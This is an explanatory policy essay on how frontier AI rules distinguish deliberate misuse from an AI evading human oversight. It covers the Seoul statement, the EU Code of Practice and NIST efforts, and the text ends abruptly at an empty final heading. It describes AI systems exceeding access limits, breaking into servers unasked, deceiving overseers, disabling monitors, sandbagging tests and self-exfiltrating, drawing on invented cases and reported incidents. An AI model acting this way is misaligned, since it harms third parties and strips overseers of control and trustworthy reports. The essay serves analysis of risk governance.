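# Evasion of human oversight and deliberate misuse as separate risks in frontier AI policy

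## Misuse, evasion of oversight and loss of control: the terms

Governments and companies that write rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, usually name two kinds of severe risk. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. Evasion of oversight is when an AI system, without anyone telling it to, acts to escape limits or supervision set by its developer or user. International statements, European and American rules, and the developers' own safety policies all make some version of this distinction, though not all in the same way.

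Two invented cases illustrate the difference. In the first, a criminal orders an AI agent (a model that can use tools to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision) to break into the badly protected server that holds a hospital's patient records and copy them. The agent does so, and the intrusion knocks the hospital's booking system offline for two days. In the second, a health economist asks the same agent for a table of the hospital's waiting times. Her company has restricted the agent to public web pages, but the published figures are incomplete. Without anyone suggesting it, the agent bypasses the restriction, breaks into the same server and copies the records to calculate the waiting times. The intrusion again knocks the booking system offline for two days.

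The harm to patients is the same in both cases, and the hospital's logs might look identical. Only the cause differs. The ordered break-in is misuse because a criminal intended it. Nobody intended the unasked break-in, which is evasion of oversight because the agent crossed a limit its operator had set without anyone instructing it to.

### Misalignment and loss of control

The unasked break-in is also a case of misalignment, which means that a model pursues something other than what its developer or user intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the relevant intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. In the ordered break-in, the agent does what its user wants but presumably what its developer forbids, so whether it is misaligned depends on whose intentions count. *An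 Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the developer's intentions, and it has a separate category of "mistakes" for harm that a system causes without, in the paper's terms, knowing that it would. The unasked break-in might belong in that category if the agent had mistaken the hospital's server for a public archive.

A model can become misaligned without anything resembling malice in its training. Bengio and colleagues describe two ordinary ways this happens. In goal misspecification, the developer or user gives the model a goal that only approximates the intended one. If the developer rewarded complete tables and never penalised unauthorised access, for example, the training rewarded breaking in to complete a table. In goal misgeneralisation, the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers once trained an agent to collect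 a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

An AI model that faithfully serves its user's goals would also serve a criminal's. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future general AI systems aligned with their users' goals would still create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse.

Loss of control is a wider term than evasion of oversight. It means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. The unasked break-in does not amount to loss of control if the economist's company notices the intrusion on Tuesday and switches the agent off that day. It would come much closer if the agent had first copied itself to the hospital's machines and kept running there without human approval. This is called autonomous replication in policy texts. Evasion of oversight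 is therefore only one route to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues mention a slow one, in which no system escapes but people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer steer.

Definitions of loss of control differ on how bad the outcome must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model and does not require the loss to be permanent. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases with no clear way to regain control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared these and other definitions, found no common one, and proposed three degrees instead. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, which would include the hospital's two bad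 days. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more radical proposal. It argues that writers on the subject rarely establish what control is before worrying about losing it, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, since disruption alone is enough. The definition is logical, but it erases the difference between the two break-ins, because a hospital that cannot book its patients has lost some control over its affairs whether or not a criminal gave the order. Most policy texts mean control of the AI system itself, and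 this narrower meaning is the one that allows a comparison with misuse.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is what it tends to do without being asked. Both break-ins require the capability to find and exploit a weak server, but only the one nobody asked for also requires the propensity.

Capability and propensity are hard to separate in practice. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which researchers gave models a goal to pursue "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. This is good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because the instruction comes close to asking for the behaviour. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) offers a broader comparison, across 13 frontier models. Most of them readily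 recognised that someone was monitoring them, but only some went on to interfere with the monitor. Those that didn't interfere may have lacked either the tendency or the skill, and counting interferences doesn't show which.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that such behaviour appeared only in rudimentary form, in particular laboratory settings, and that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. At least the part about laboratory settings is now out of date. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security vendor Mitiga counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorised actions during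 training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, and those affected include the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. The executive also gives a higher tally of his own, more than 80, which deserves some caution because he sells protection against such incidents.

### Two phrases that point both ways

"Safeguard circumvention" means getting past any measure that prevents or limits harm, such as refusals, access limits, isolation or monitoring. The term covers both a person getting past limits on what a model will do for him and a model getting past limits on what it can reach. In the ordered break-in, the criminal may first have to overcome the model's refusal to hack, perhaps by claiming that the hospital has hired him to test its security. Practitioners call this jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that lead the model to produce what its developer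 trained it to withhold. In the unasked break-in, the agent gets past the restriction to public web pages. A developer could completely fix either problem without addressing the other.

"Manipulation" has the same problem. Bengio and colleagues define it as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, for some goal, without that person's full awareness, and deception as systematically inducing false beliefs. Neither definition specifies who manipulates or deceives whom. If the agent takes the records and then tells the economist that all its figures came from public pages, it has deceived the person overseeing it. If the criminal has the agent write thousands of messages to patients, in the hospital's name, asking for their bank details, a person is using the model to deceive the public, and the agent may have been candid with its user throughout. Bengio and colleagues make much the same distinction,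 treating influence and manipulation as a risk from malicious use and listing deception among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.

Only the surrounding text can show which meaning a drafter intended. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication as ways for a model to evade human oversight, which makes clear that the model is the one doing the evading. Without such a clause, two readers can agree to the same sentence and test for different things.

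### What a category does in policy

Lawmakers, agencies and companies attach duties to categories of risk, so the category determines what a developer must test for, report and guard against. Stix and colleagues give examples. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers must identify, respond to and report. The European code classes it as a systemic risk, so developers must assess and mitigate it. A bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss of control.

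That bill's definition of loss of control includes a system that operates beyond the scope its human designers or operators intended. Read literally, this definition covers the unasked break-in, which falls well short of loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. Stix and colleagues worry that a loose definition makes false alarms more likely, and that without a workable one officials may miss the early signs of something serious.

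Within one year, the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked on two classifications that would group the hospital's two break-ins differently. In slides from May 2026, NIST proposed one category for attacks on an AI system and another, "misuse or malfunction", for harm that comes from a system's use or failure. Both break-ins belong in the second category. In October, NIST and two security agencies published practices for handling a "control incident". According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, their definition covers only significant actions that nobody instructed, which excludes the break-in that someone ordered. By November, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST was considering a general guide with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and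 other unintended actions. It was also considering a separate document for highly capable agents that stray outside their task during training and evaluation. These different groupings are coherent because a team restoring the booking system can use one manual for both break-ins, while a team repairing the agent probably can't.

### Five questions

Five questions help clarify how the distinction between misuse and evasion of oversight applies to a given text or incident: who acts, what testers measure, which safeguards apply, when the duty begins, and who is responsible for the harm.

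It is harder to tell who is acting in real cases than in the hospital examples. A person may order an agent to free itself from human control, which would be both misuse and loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues take this possibility seriously. An outsider may also turn an agent against its own user by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. The American agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, because an adversary supplied the instruction. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a harder case. The developer Anthropic had set its model Claude a capture-the-flag exercise, a security game in which the player hunts for hidden data on a target system. The prompt set no boundaries and led Claude to believe that it had no internet access. Claude did have access, and it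 treated the real systems it found as part of the game. Anthropic says Claude followed its general instructions. The institute calls the incident a clear case of unauthorised resource acquisition, in which the model continued after its own reasoning had flagged a problem. Both descriptions can be true, because the test people built was faulty and the model still carried on.

What testers measure depends partly on whether a person or the model initiates the harm. If the concern is criminal misuse, the developer needs to measure what the model is capable of doing for someone determined to extract its help. If the concern is an agent breaking into a system unasked, testers also need to observe what it does when a task makes a break-in possible but does not encourage it. The model being tested can affect the result. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than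 usual on capability tests when given information that a high score would bring restrictions, and they note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

A refusal may stop the criminal, but it doesn't help in the economist's case because she requests nothing that anyone would want refused. Limits on the agent's access and permissions can help in both cases, as can monitoring if somebody acts on it. An agent with no route to the hospital's network cannot break into it, whether or not a person tells it to. Bengio and colleagues therefore count the deployment environment as a factor in loss of control, along with capability and propensity.

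A criminal outside the company generally needs access to a model before he can misuse it, so rules against misuse can concentrate on release (leaving aside theft and dishonest employees). But an agent can evade oversight before release, during training, evaluation or internal use (the developer's use of its own model). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* emphasizes internal use because developers already delegate a growing share of their research to agents. A misaligned agent doing this research could sabotage the tests of its successor, which the company might then start using with too few safeguards. If the duty began only at release, it would not cover these risks. The American agencies' voluntary practices start earlier, with a risk assessment before a training run begins.

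Responsibility for the harm is the least settled of the five. The criminal clearly answers for the break-in they ordered, perhaps along with a developer whose safeguards were careless. For the break-in nobody asked for, the candidates are the economist who requested a table, the company that set a sensible restriction, the developer that trained the agent, and the hospital that left a server badly protected. Bengio and colleagues list liability for harm by agents as an open problem for policymakers, and a harder one when several agents interact and nobody can tell when or how the failure occurred. The hospital may not hear about the break-in promptly. Mitiga's executive says OpenAI notified Australia of its breach after 84 days.

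## The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024

On 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 states and a representative of the European Union closed the two-day AI Seoul Summit with a joint statement. Paragraph 1.3 covers the misuse of models to obtain weapons, and paragraph 1.4 covers models that evade human oversight. The ministers recognised that both could pose severe risks. The statement imposes no legal duties, but no other summit in the series has described evasion of oversight in such detail.

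### What paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 cover

Under paragraph 1.3, a model could pose a severe risk if it can "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means to deliver them. Under paragraph 1.4, a model could also pose a severe risk if it has a "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The ministers listed three ways a model could evade oversight: safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, and autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission".

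The weapons paragraph is narrow, leaving out nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and any action by states. It relies on existing law, citing the chemical and biological weapons conventions and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep such weapons from non-state actors. Paragraph 1.4 cites no law, presumably because no treaty covers AI systems that evade human oversight.

Of these two paragraphs, only the one on oversight mentions propensity, although paragraph 1.2 lists "propensities" among the possible criteria for assessing the risks of any frontier model. The difference is probably due to who starts the harm. Someone who wants a nerve agent will ask for help, so it doesn't matter whether the model would offer the recipe unprompted. In the cases that paragraph 1.4 describes, the model could act without being asked, so the risk depends on its propensity to do so.

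The "or" in "capability or propensity" makes the category wide. Suppose the economist's agent tries to get into the hospital's server forty times and fails every time. It has the propensity but not the capability, though a better version might succeed. Paragraph 1.4 covers that agent, as well as a model that could break out of its test environment but has never tried. Including the second is a sensible precaution, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. Read literally, though, the paragraph covers any model that is good enough at hacking. If the ministers had written "and", the category would have been much smaller and would have depended on tests of propensity, which are hard to do well.

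A model's propensity to evade oversight is also difficult to measure. The ministers wanted to identify the point at which a risk would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". For weapons, this is simple in principle, because testers can switch off the model's refusals and see what it can do. The equivalent test for propensity is much less clear. Developers reduce a model's tendency to evade oversight partly by training it, and a tester who undoes that training is left with a different model. The statement does not address this problem.

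The statement also uses "manipulation" in two senses. Paragraph 1.2 lists "robustness against malicious adversarial attacks and manipulation" among the things to consider when assessing a model, which refers to people manipulating the model. In paragraph 1.4, the model manipulates people to escape their oversight. The European Union's Code of Practice later made harmful manipulation a separate risk from loss of control.

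### Why paragraph 1.4 also mentions misuse

The ministers give the two risks separate paragraphs, then mention them together at the end of paragraph 1.4, where they acknowledge the need to prevent "the misuse or misalignment" of models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities". They don't explain the pairing, but there are two plausible reasons for it.

Paragraph 1.3 of the Seoul Ministerial Statement deals only with chemical and biological weapons, so it does not cover a criminal who orders an AI agent to break into a hospital. An agent that can work for hours by itself is useful to such a criminal for much the same reasons that it is hard to supervise, so a paragraph about such agents would almost certainly have to cover this kind of misuse.

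A person might also order an agent to escape. If a criminal tells an agent to copy itself onto other people's machines, a human has explicitly approved the copying, so it doesn't fit the ministers' description of autonomous replication, which is limited to copying without human approval. The statement still covers this case under the word "misuse".

The only safeguard the ministers name for either problem is "the capacity for meaningful human oversight". This helps against misuse only if the overseer is someone other than the user, since a criminal may closely supervise the agent he is using.

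The ministers also asked for more empirical data on the risks from advanced agents, a request they did not make about weapons. The evidence six months earlier helps explain why. The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, had separate roundtables on misuse and loss of control, which the UK government summarised in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The misuse group concluded that the best models of the day already made it slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers to carry out cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. The loss-of-control group found current systems relatively easy to control, since they needed human prompting and generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal. The group thought it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but it also saw too little evidence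 to rule out that a future system could pose an existential threat "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled".

At the time, there was a little evidence about misuse and almost none about evasion. The reasons for reassurance have since weakened because agents now plan and act over long tasks. The incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 provide some of the data the ministers wanted.

### Where the wording came from

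Parts of paragraph 1.4 resemble three earlier texts. The resemblance is the only evidence that the paragraph drew on them, because the ministers credit the Bletchley summit in general terms and do not say where particular phrases came from.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) had already contrasted the two risks. It traces substantial risks to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This distinction depends on whether somebody means to cause the harm and hardly at all on what the model does. "Issues of control" could include a system that ignores a stop command because of an ordinary bug. The declaration separately mentions the capability to "manipulate content or generate deceptive content" alongside the risks of AI in daily life, which suggests that the signatories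 were thinking of forged material and not of a model lying to its overseers.

The phrase about evading oversight has a close relative in an American text from the same week. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It gives three examples:

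- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the search for weaknesses and their exploitation
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

Like the Seoul statement, this definition treats deception as a means of escaping oversight. But it also treats evasion as a task, and depends only on how well a model can perform it. A model therefore meets the definition even if it has safeguards to stop users "taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities". Disregarding safeguards makes good sense for weapons but fits evasion less well, because a model can evade oversight without any user taking advantage of anything. In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre called all three risks "somewhat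 speculative", though he thought the best models of the time showed early abilities that pointed towards them.

The leaders at Seoul endorsed by name the G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code asks developers to pay attention to several risks, including weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and, as a separate item, models "making copies of themselves" or training other models. Its instructions on testing cover risks "whether accidental or intentional", so the copying is a concern whoever starts it. The Seoul ministers narrowed this in paragraph 1.4 by adding the condition about human approval. A developer that tells a model to copy itself as an experiment is running the risk listed in the G7 code, but probably not the one in paragraph 1.4.

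The code also calls for developers to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". An "AI actor" is presumably a person or organisation, as in the OECD principles on which the code builds. If so, the ministers in Seoul kept the idea of circumventing safeguards but applied it to AI models.

None of these three passages mentions propensity. The Seoul statement is the first in this line of texts to include the idea that a model's inclinations could themselves amount to a severe risk.

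The American definition lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. In June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which also singles out certain frontier models, but only by their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order calls for a classified process to measure those capabilities, and it invites developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Of the three examples in the 2023 definition, only cyberattacks remain as a criterion. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack. Evasion of oversight returned to federal guidance in October 2026, with the voluntary practices on control incidents.

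### Who signed and what they promised

The signatories differ slightly from Bletchley's. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but did not sign at Seoul, although the European Union, which includes Ireland, did. Mexico and New Zealand signed at Seoul but had not been at Bletchley. The important absence is China's. Its representatives took part in the ministerial discussions, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, but China did not join the agreement. The British announcement gives no reason. China had accepted the Bletchley Declaration's looser language about "issues of control", so it had not objected to the topic as such.

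The countries' main promise was to develop shared thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes severe unless someone mitigates it. The UK government described this as the first such agreement between countries. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work together on where risks become severe.

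The statement itself is more cautious. The ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, researchers and civil society on identifying thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. They also plan to define the "capabilities that could pose severe risks", but the plan does not mention propensity. Nor does the British announcement published the same day, which refers only to AI's "ability to evade human oversight". Thresholds based on this plan might have measured only half of what paragraph 1.4 describes, because they could have identified models able to evade oversight while missing less capable models that repeatedly try to.

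The day before, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had made a firmer promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's announcement, each would publish a safety framework before the French summit, setting out how it measures risks and when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep a risk below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The announcement gives misuse by bad actors, not evasion, as an example of what the frameworks would examine. But the promise to stop development as well as release is better suited to evasion than to most misuse, because a model can evade oversight while the company is still training it.

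### What became of the thresholds

Some people expected the next summit to take up the thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* advised the French organisers to learn from civil nuclear power and aviation, and called the summit a unique opportunity to agree on next steps for large-scale risks.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, one original aim of the series was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their safety frameworks. The frameworks were due at Paris, but RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* points out that the programme had no follow-up on them, and calls the summit a setback for global AI risk management. The governments left without shared thresholds for either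 weapons or evasion.

The AI Action Summit produced a general declaration, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which covers only civil uses of AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it. The British government told the BBC that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later, a minister repeated this explanation in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). The missing thresholds would fit the complaint, but it is too general to show that they were the reason for Britain's refusal. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

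The companies' commitments remained in place, at least on paper, after the summits turned to other subjects. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories and regards the future of such standards as an open question after that shift. In practice, the job of setting thresholds passed to the companies, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each defined their own.

The summit in New Delhi in February 2026 moved further away. Its declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) is mostly about access to AI, skills, science, energy and economic growth. In a section on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", the participants recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. The participants don't ask for a threshold, though one could conceivably develop from shared benchmarks. The declaration doesn't mention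 misuse or human oversight, and it doesn't contain the word "risk".

The New Delhi Declaration was easier to sign. Its published list of endorsers has 87 countries, along with the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund. They include China, which had not signed the Seoul statement, and the United States and the United Kingdom, which had not signed the Paris one. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

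## The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies that develop the most advanced AI models. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that gives those companies a detailed way to meet these duties. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety and security must assess four risks, including loss of control. The code treats evasion of oversight as a possible cause of these risks rather than as one of the four.

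### Legal standing

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must comply with the AI Act in some other way. In the statement that opens the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting call the code a tool for complying with the Act. Signing is probably the easier option, because the European Commission (2025) says that providers can rely on the chapter to meet their obligations. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

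The chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. The drafters wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

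EU lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 110*, which helps courts interpret the law but imposes no duties. It cites "international approaches" that drew attention to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", a phrase that matches the Bletchley Declaration word for word. It also lists weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that make copies of themselves, much as the G7's code of conduct did. The lawmakers therefore started from Bletchley's distinction, which depends on intent, but the Code of Practice sorts the risks differently.

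### The four risks

Appendix 1.4 of the chapter lists four "specified systemic risks", which signatories must assess for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, from enabling attacks or accidents
- loss of control, from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"
- cyber offence, from enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
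- harmful manipulation, from enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do

The definitions of weapons risk, cyber offence and manipulation all use the word "enabling". They describe what a model makes possible, usually for somebody else, and the first two mention "malicious actors". By contrast, the definition of loss of control describes what people can no longer do.

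Under this definition, loss of control does not depend on who started it. An agent that copies itself on a criminal's orders falls outside the Seoul ministers' description of autonomous replication, but it meets the drafters' definition if nobody can then shut it down. A company could easily miss this, because the causes the drafters list, which include misalignment, self-replication, deception and power-seeking, all concern the model's own behaviour.

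The other three risks also extend beyond misuse. The weapons category covers accidents, and a model might "enable" a wave of cyberattacks by carrying them out unasked. The Code lists lower barriers for malicious actors under cyber offence, but its glossary defines any list introduced by "including" as non-exhaustive.

Neither hospital break-in would amount to one of the four risks by itself. A single attack on a badly protected server is not large-scale or sophisticated, and the economist's company can still switch its agent off. But the code is about risks that stem from a model, and the developer would learn something from either break-in about what the model might do on a larger scale.

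### Evading oversight as a source of risk

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to evade human oversight". It groups them into capabilities, propensities, and the circumstances in which a model operates. A source is any factor that might give rise to a systemic risk, alone or with others, so one source can contribute to several risks.

A model skilled at evading oversight might escape its developer's control. The same skill would help a criminal commit cyber offence, such as using an agent to attack a bank while avoiding the developer's monitoring. Hacking skill also contributes to both risks, since an agent could use it to attack a target that a person has chosen or to escape its test environment.

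None of the listed propensities directly matches evading oversight, but several come close, including misalignment with human intent, "power-seeking" and harmful resistance to having one's goals changed. Another is "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests. Lawlessness fits the economist's agent better than power-seeking does, because the agent took patients' records to complete a table and nothing about the case suggests that it had any further aim.

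The circumstances include a model's access to tools, the level of human oversight, how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards, and the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors who might misuse it. The same appendix therefore treats human malice and a model's own tendencies as inputs to one assessment. This handles mixed cases sensibly. An agent with a weak tendency to exceed its limits might be fairly safe when working with public web pages, but much less safe with hacking tools and a user who encourages it.

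### Manipulation, deception and insiders

At Seoul, manipulation was one of the ways a model could evade oversight. The code treats it mostly as a separate risk and focuses mainly on influence on the public. It mentions damage to democratic processes and people who cannot reasonably detect that someone or something is influencing them.

The Code doesn't fully separate harmful manipulation from loss of control. "High-stakes decision-makers" could include the executive who decides whether to release a model. If the model used false claims to persuade her that its safety tests had gone well, this might count as harmful manipulation and would also be relevant to loss of control.

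The Code uses the term "deception" in describing both risks. Its glossary defines deception as model behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that involves evading oversight, such as detecting a test and deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). The Code lists deception as a possible cause of loss of control, where the model misleads its overseers, and as a method of harmful manipulation, where the people misled are mostly voters and officials.

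The glossary's most unusual entry is probably "insider threats". In ordinary security work, an insider is an employee or contractor with access to sensitive systems. The drafters added AI models, so their examples range from disgruntled employees to "model self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. Signatories must protect against both. The measures for staff include background checks and training, and those for models include sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and checks for tampering in training data.

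The drafters' stated aim for the sandbox requirement, however, is limited to stopping a model from exfiltrating its own weights. That aim doesn't cover an agent that escapes its sandbox and breaks into a hospital's network without moving its weights.

The Code also exempts companies from applying the security measures to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. This exemption fits theft better than sabotage. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but a weak model with access to the company's systems could still do some damage there.

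### One process for all four risks

All four risks go through one process. Signatories first write a framework for managing systemic risks, then apply it to each model.

The company first lists the risks, always including the four specified ones. It must also consider others, such as risks to privacy, critical infrastructure or democratic processes, and decide whether they are systemic for this model. It then develops scenarios for each risk on the list. For cyber offence, a criminal might order the agent into the hospital's network, while for loss of control, the agent might enter the network unasked and then resist attempts to stop it.

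In the analysis stage, the company tests the model, works out how each scenario might unfold, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them by sandbagging. The first rule suits misuse and the second suits evasion, but the company must follow both for every risk. Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

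The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must define the tiers by capability and may also use propensity. For loss of control, a company could therefore set a tier at "able to break out of a standard test environment" without setting one at "has tried to". The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would still learn about the model's propensities because companies must describe them in their reports, but no tier has to depend on them.

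The decision also has to include a safety margin that accounts for improvements in the model after testing, weak tests, and safeguards that fail. The Code describes such failures as "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" and does not specify whether a person or the model is responsible. The ambiguity does no harm here, because a good margin would allow for both.

If a risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has dealt with the risk. It can restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, or do both, and then it assesses the risks again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a cycle that continues until every identified risk is acceptable. The suggested safeguards include teaching the model to refuse certain requests, giving access only to vetted users, and protecting the other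 safeguards from a model that could undermine them. A company may need a different set of safeguards for each scenario.

Finally, the company must give the AI Office a report that justifies releasing the model, describes the tests and includes sample results from each. The report must also explain how the company uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, which is useful for assessing the risk of sabotage during internal use. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report at least every six months.

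A shared process avoids testing the same hacking skill twice, and it stops a company from assessing misuse thoroughly while ignoring everything else. Its timing suits evasion less well, because an agent may break out during training, months before its first full assessment. The Code requires that assessment before a model reaches the market and again when something important changes. Earlier in development, companies must still assess risks continuously, but they can use lighter tests at points they choose.

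### The drafts of 2024 and 2025

From the beginning, the drafters considered how to classify risks. The consultation form for the first draft, *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), asks for comments on its section "Taxonomy of systemic risks". Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, one with its assessment, one with technical safeguards and one with governance (*Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

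The four headings seem to have been in place by the spring of 2025. *Safety and Security Framework*, an example that the evaluation organisation METR wrote for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the third draft and covers cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The commitments changed more. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. The drafters also replaced numerical performance indicators with sharper reporting duties.

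The drafters' formal reason for choosing these four risks is that they took account of international approaches, as recital 110 and Article 56 of the Act direct. Because the recital repeats the Bletchley Declaration, the code includes loss of control partly on the authority of a political statement with no legal force.

The chapter's recitals give a reasonable justification for assessing loss of control, even if one doesn't accept a declaration by governments as evidence. In them, signatories accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. They also agree to consider the direction of research when they identify risks, so it isn't enough that today's model seems harmless. However, the recitals don't specify how much weight a company should give a scenario that nobody has observed.

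### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
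| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is the same whether or not anybody told the model to act. The developer would have five days to report either hospital break-in if it were serious enough, and the same deadline would probably apply to the intrusion by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The drafters' term "(self-)exfiltration" covers both theft by a person and escape by a model.

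The cause matters later, when the company has to send a root-cause analysis covering the model's inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. The inputs would show the criminal's instruction in the case of the ordered break-in, and a request for a table of waiting times in the case of the unasked one. The final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident, with updates at least every four weeks until then.

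The deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved, or suspects it with reasonable likelihood. A company with poor monitoring may suspect nothing for months. An agent that conceals its actions can therefore delay the report without the company missing a deadline. A careful criminal can cause the same delay, although in that case the company has some chance of learning about the crime from the victim or the police.

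An agent that tries forty times to enter the hospital's server and never succeeds has probably caused a "near miss", a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. A near miss has no reporting deadline of its own, but it can oblige the company to reassess its framework and update its report on the model. The AI Office may therefore learn of a worrying propensity, though more slowly than it would learn of a successful attack.

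### Enforcement since August 2026

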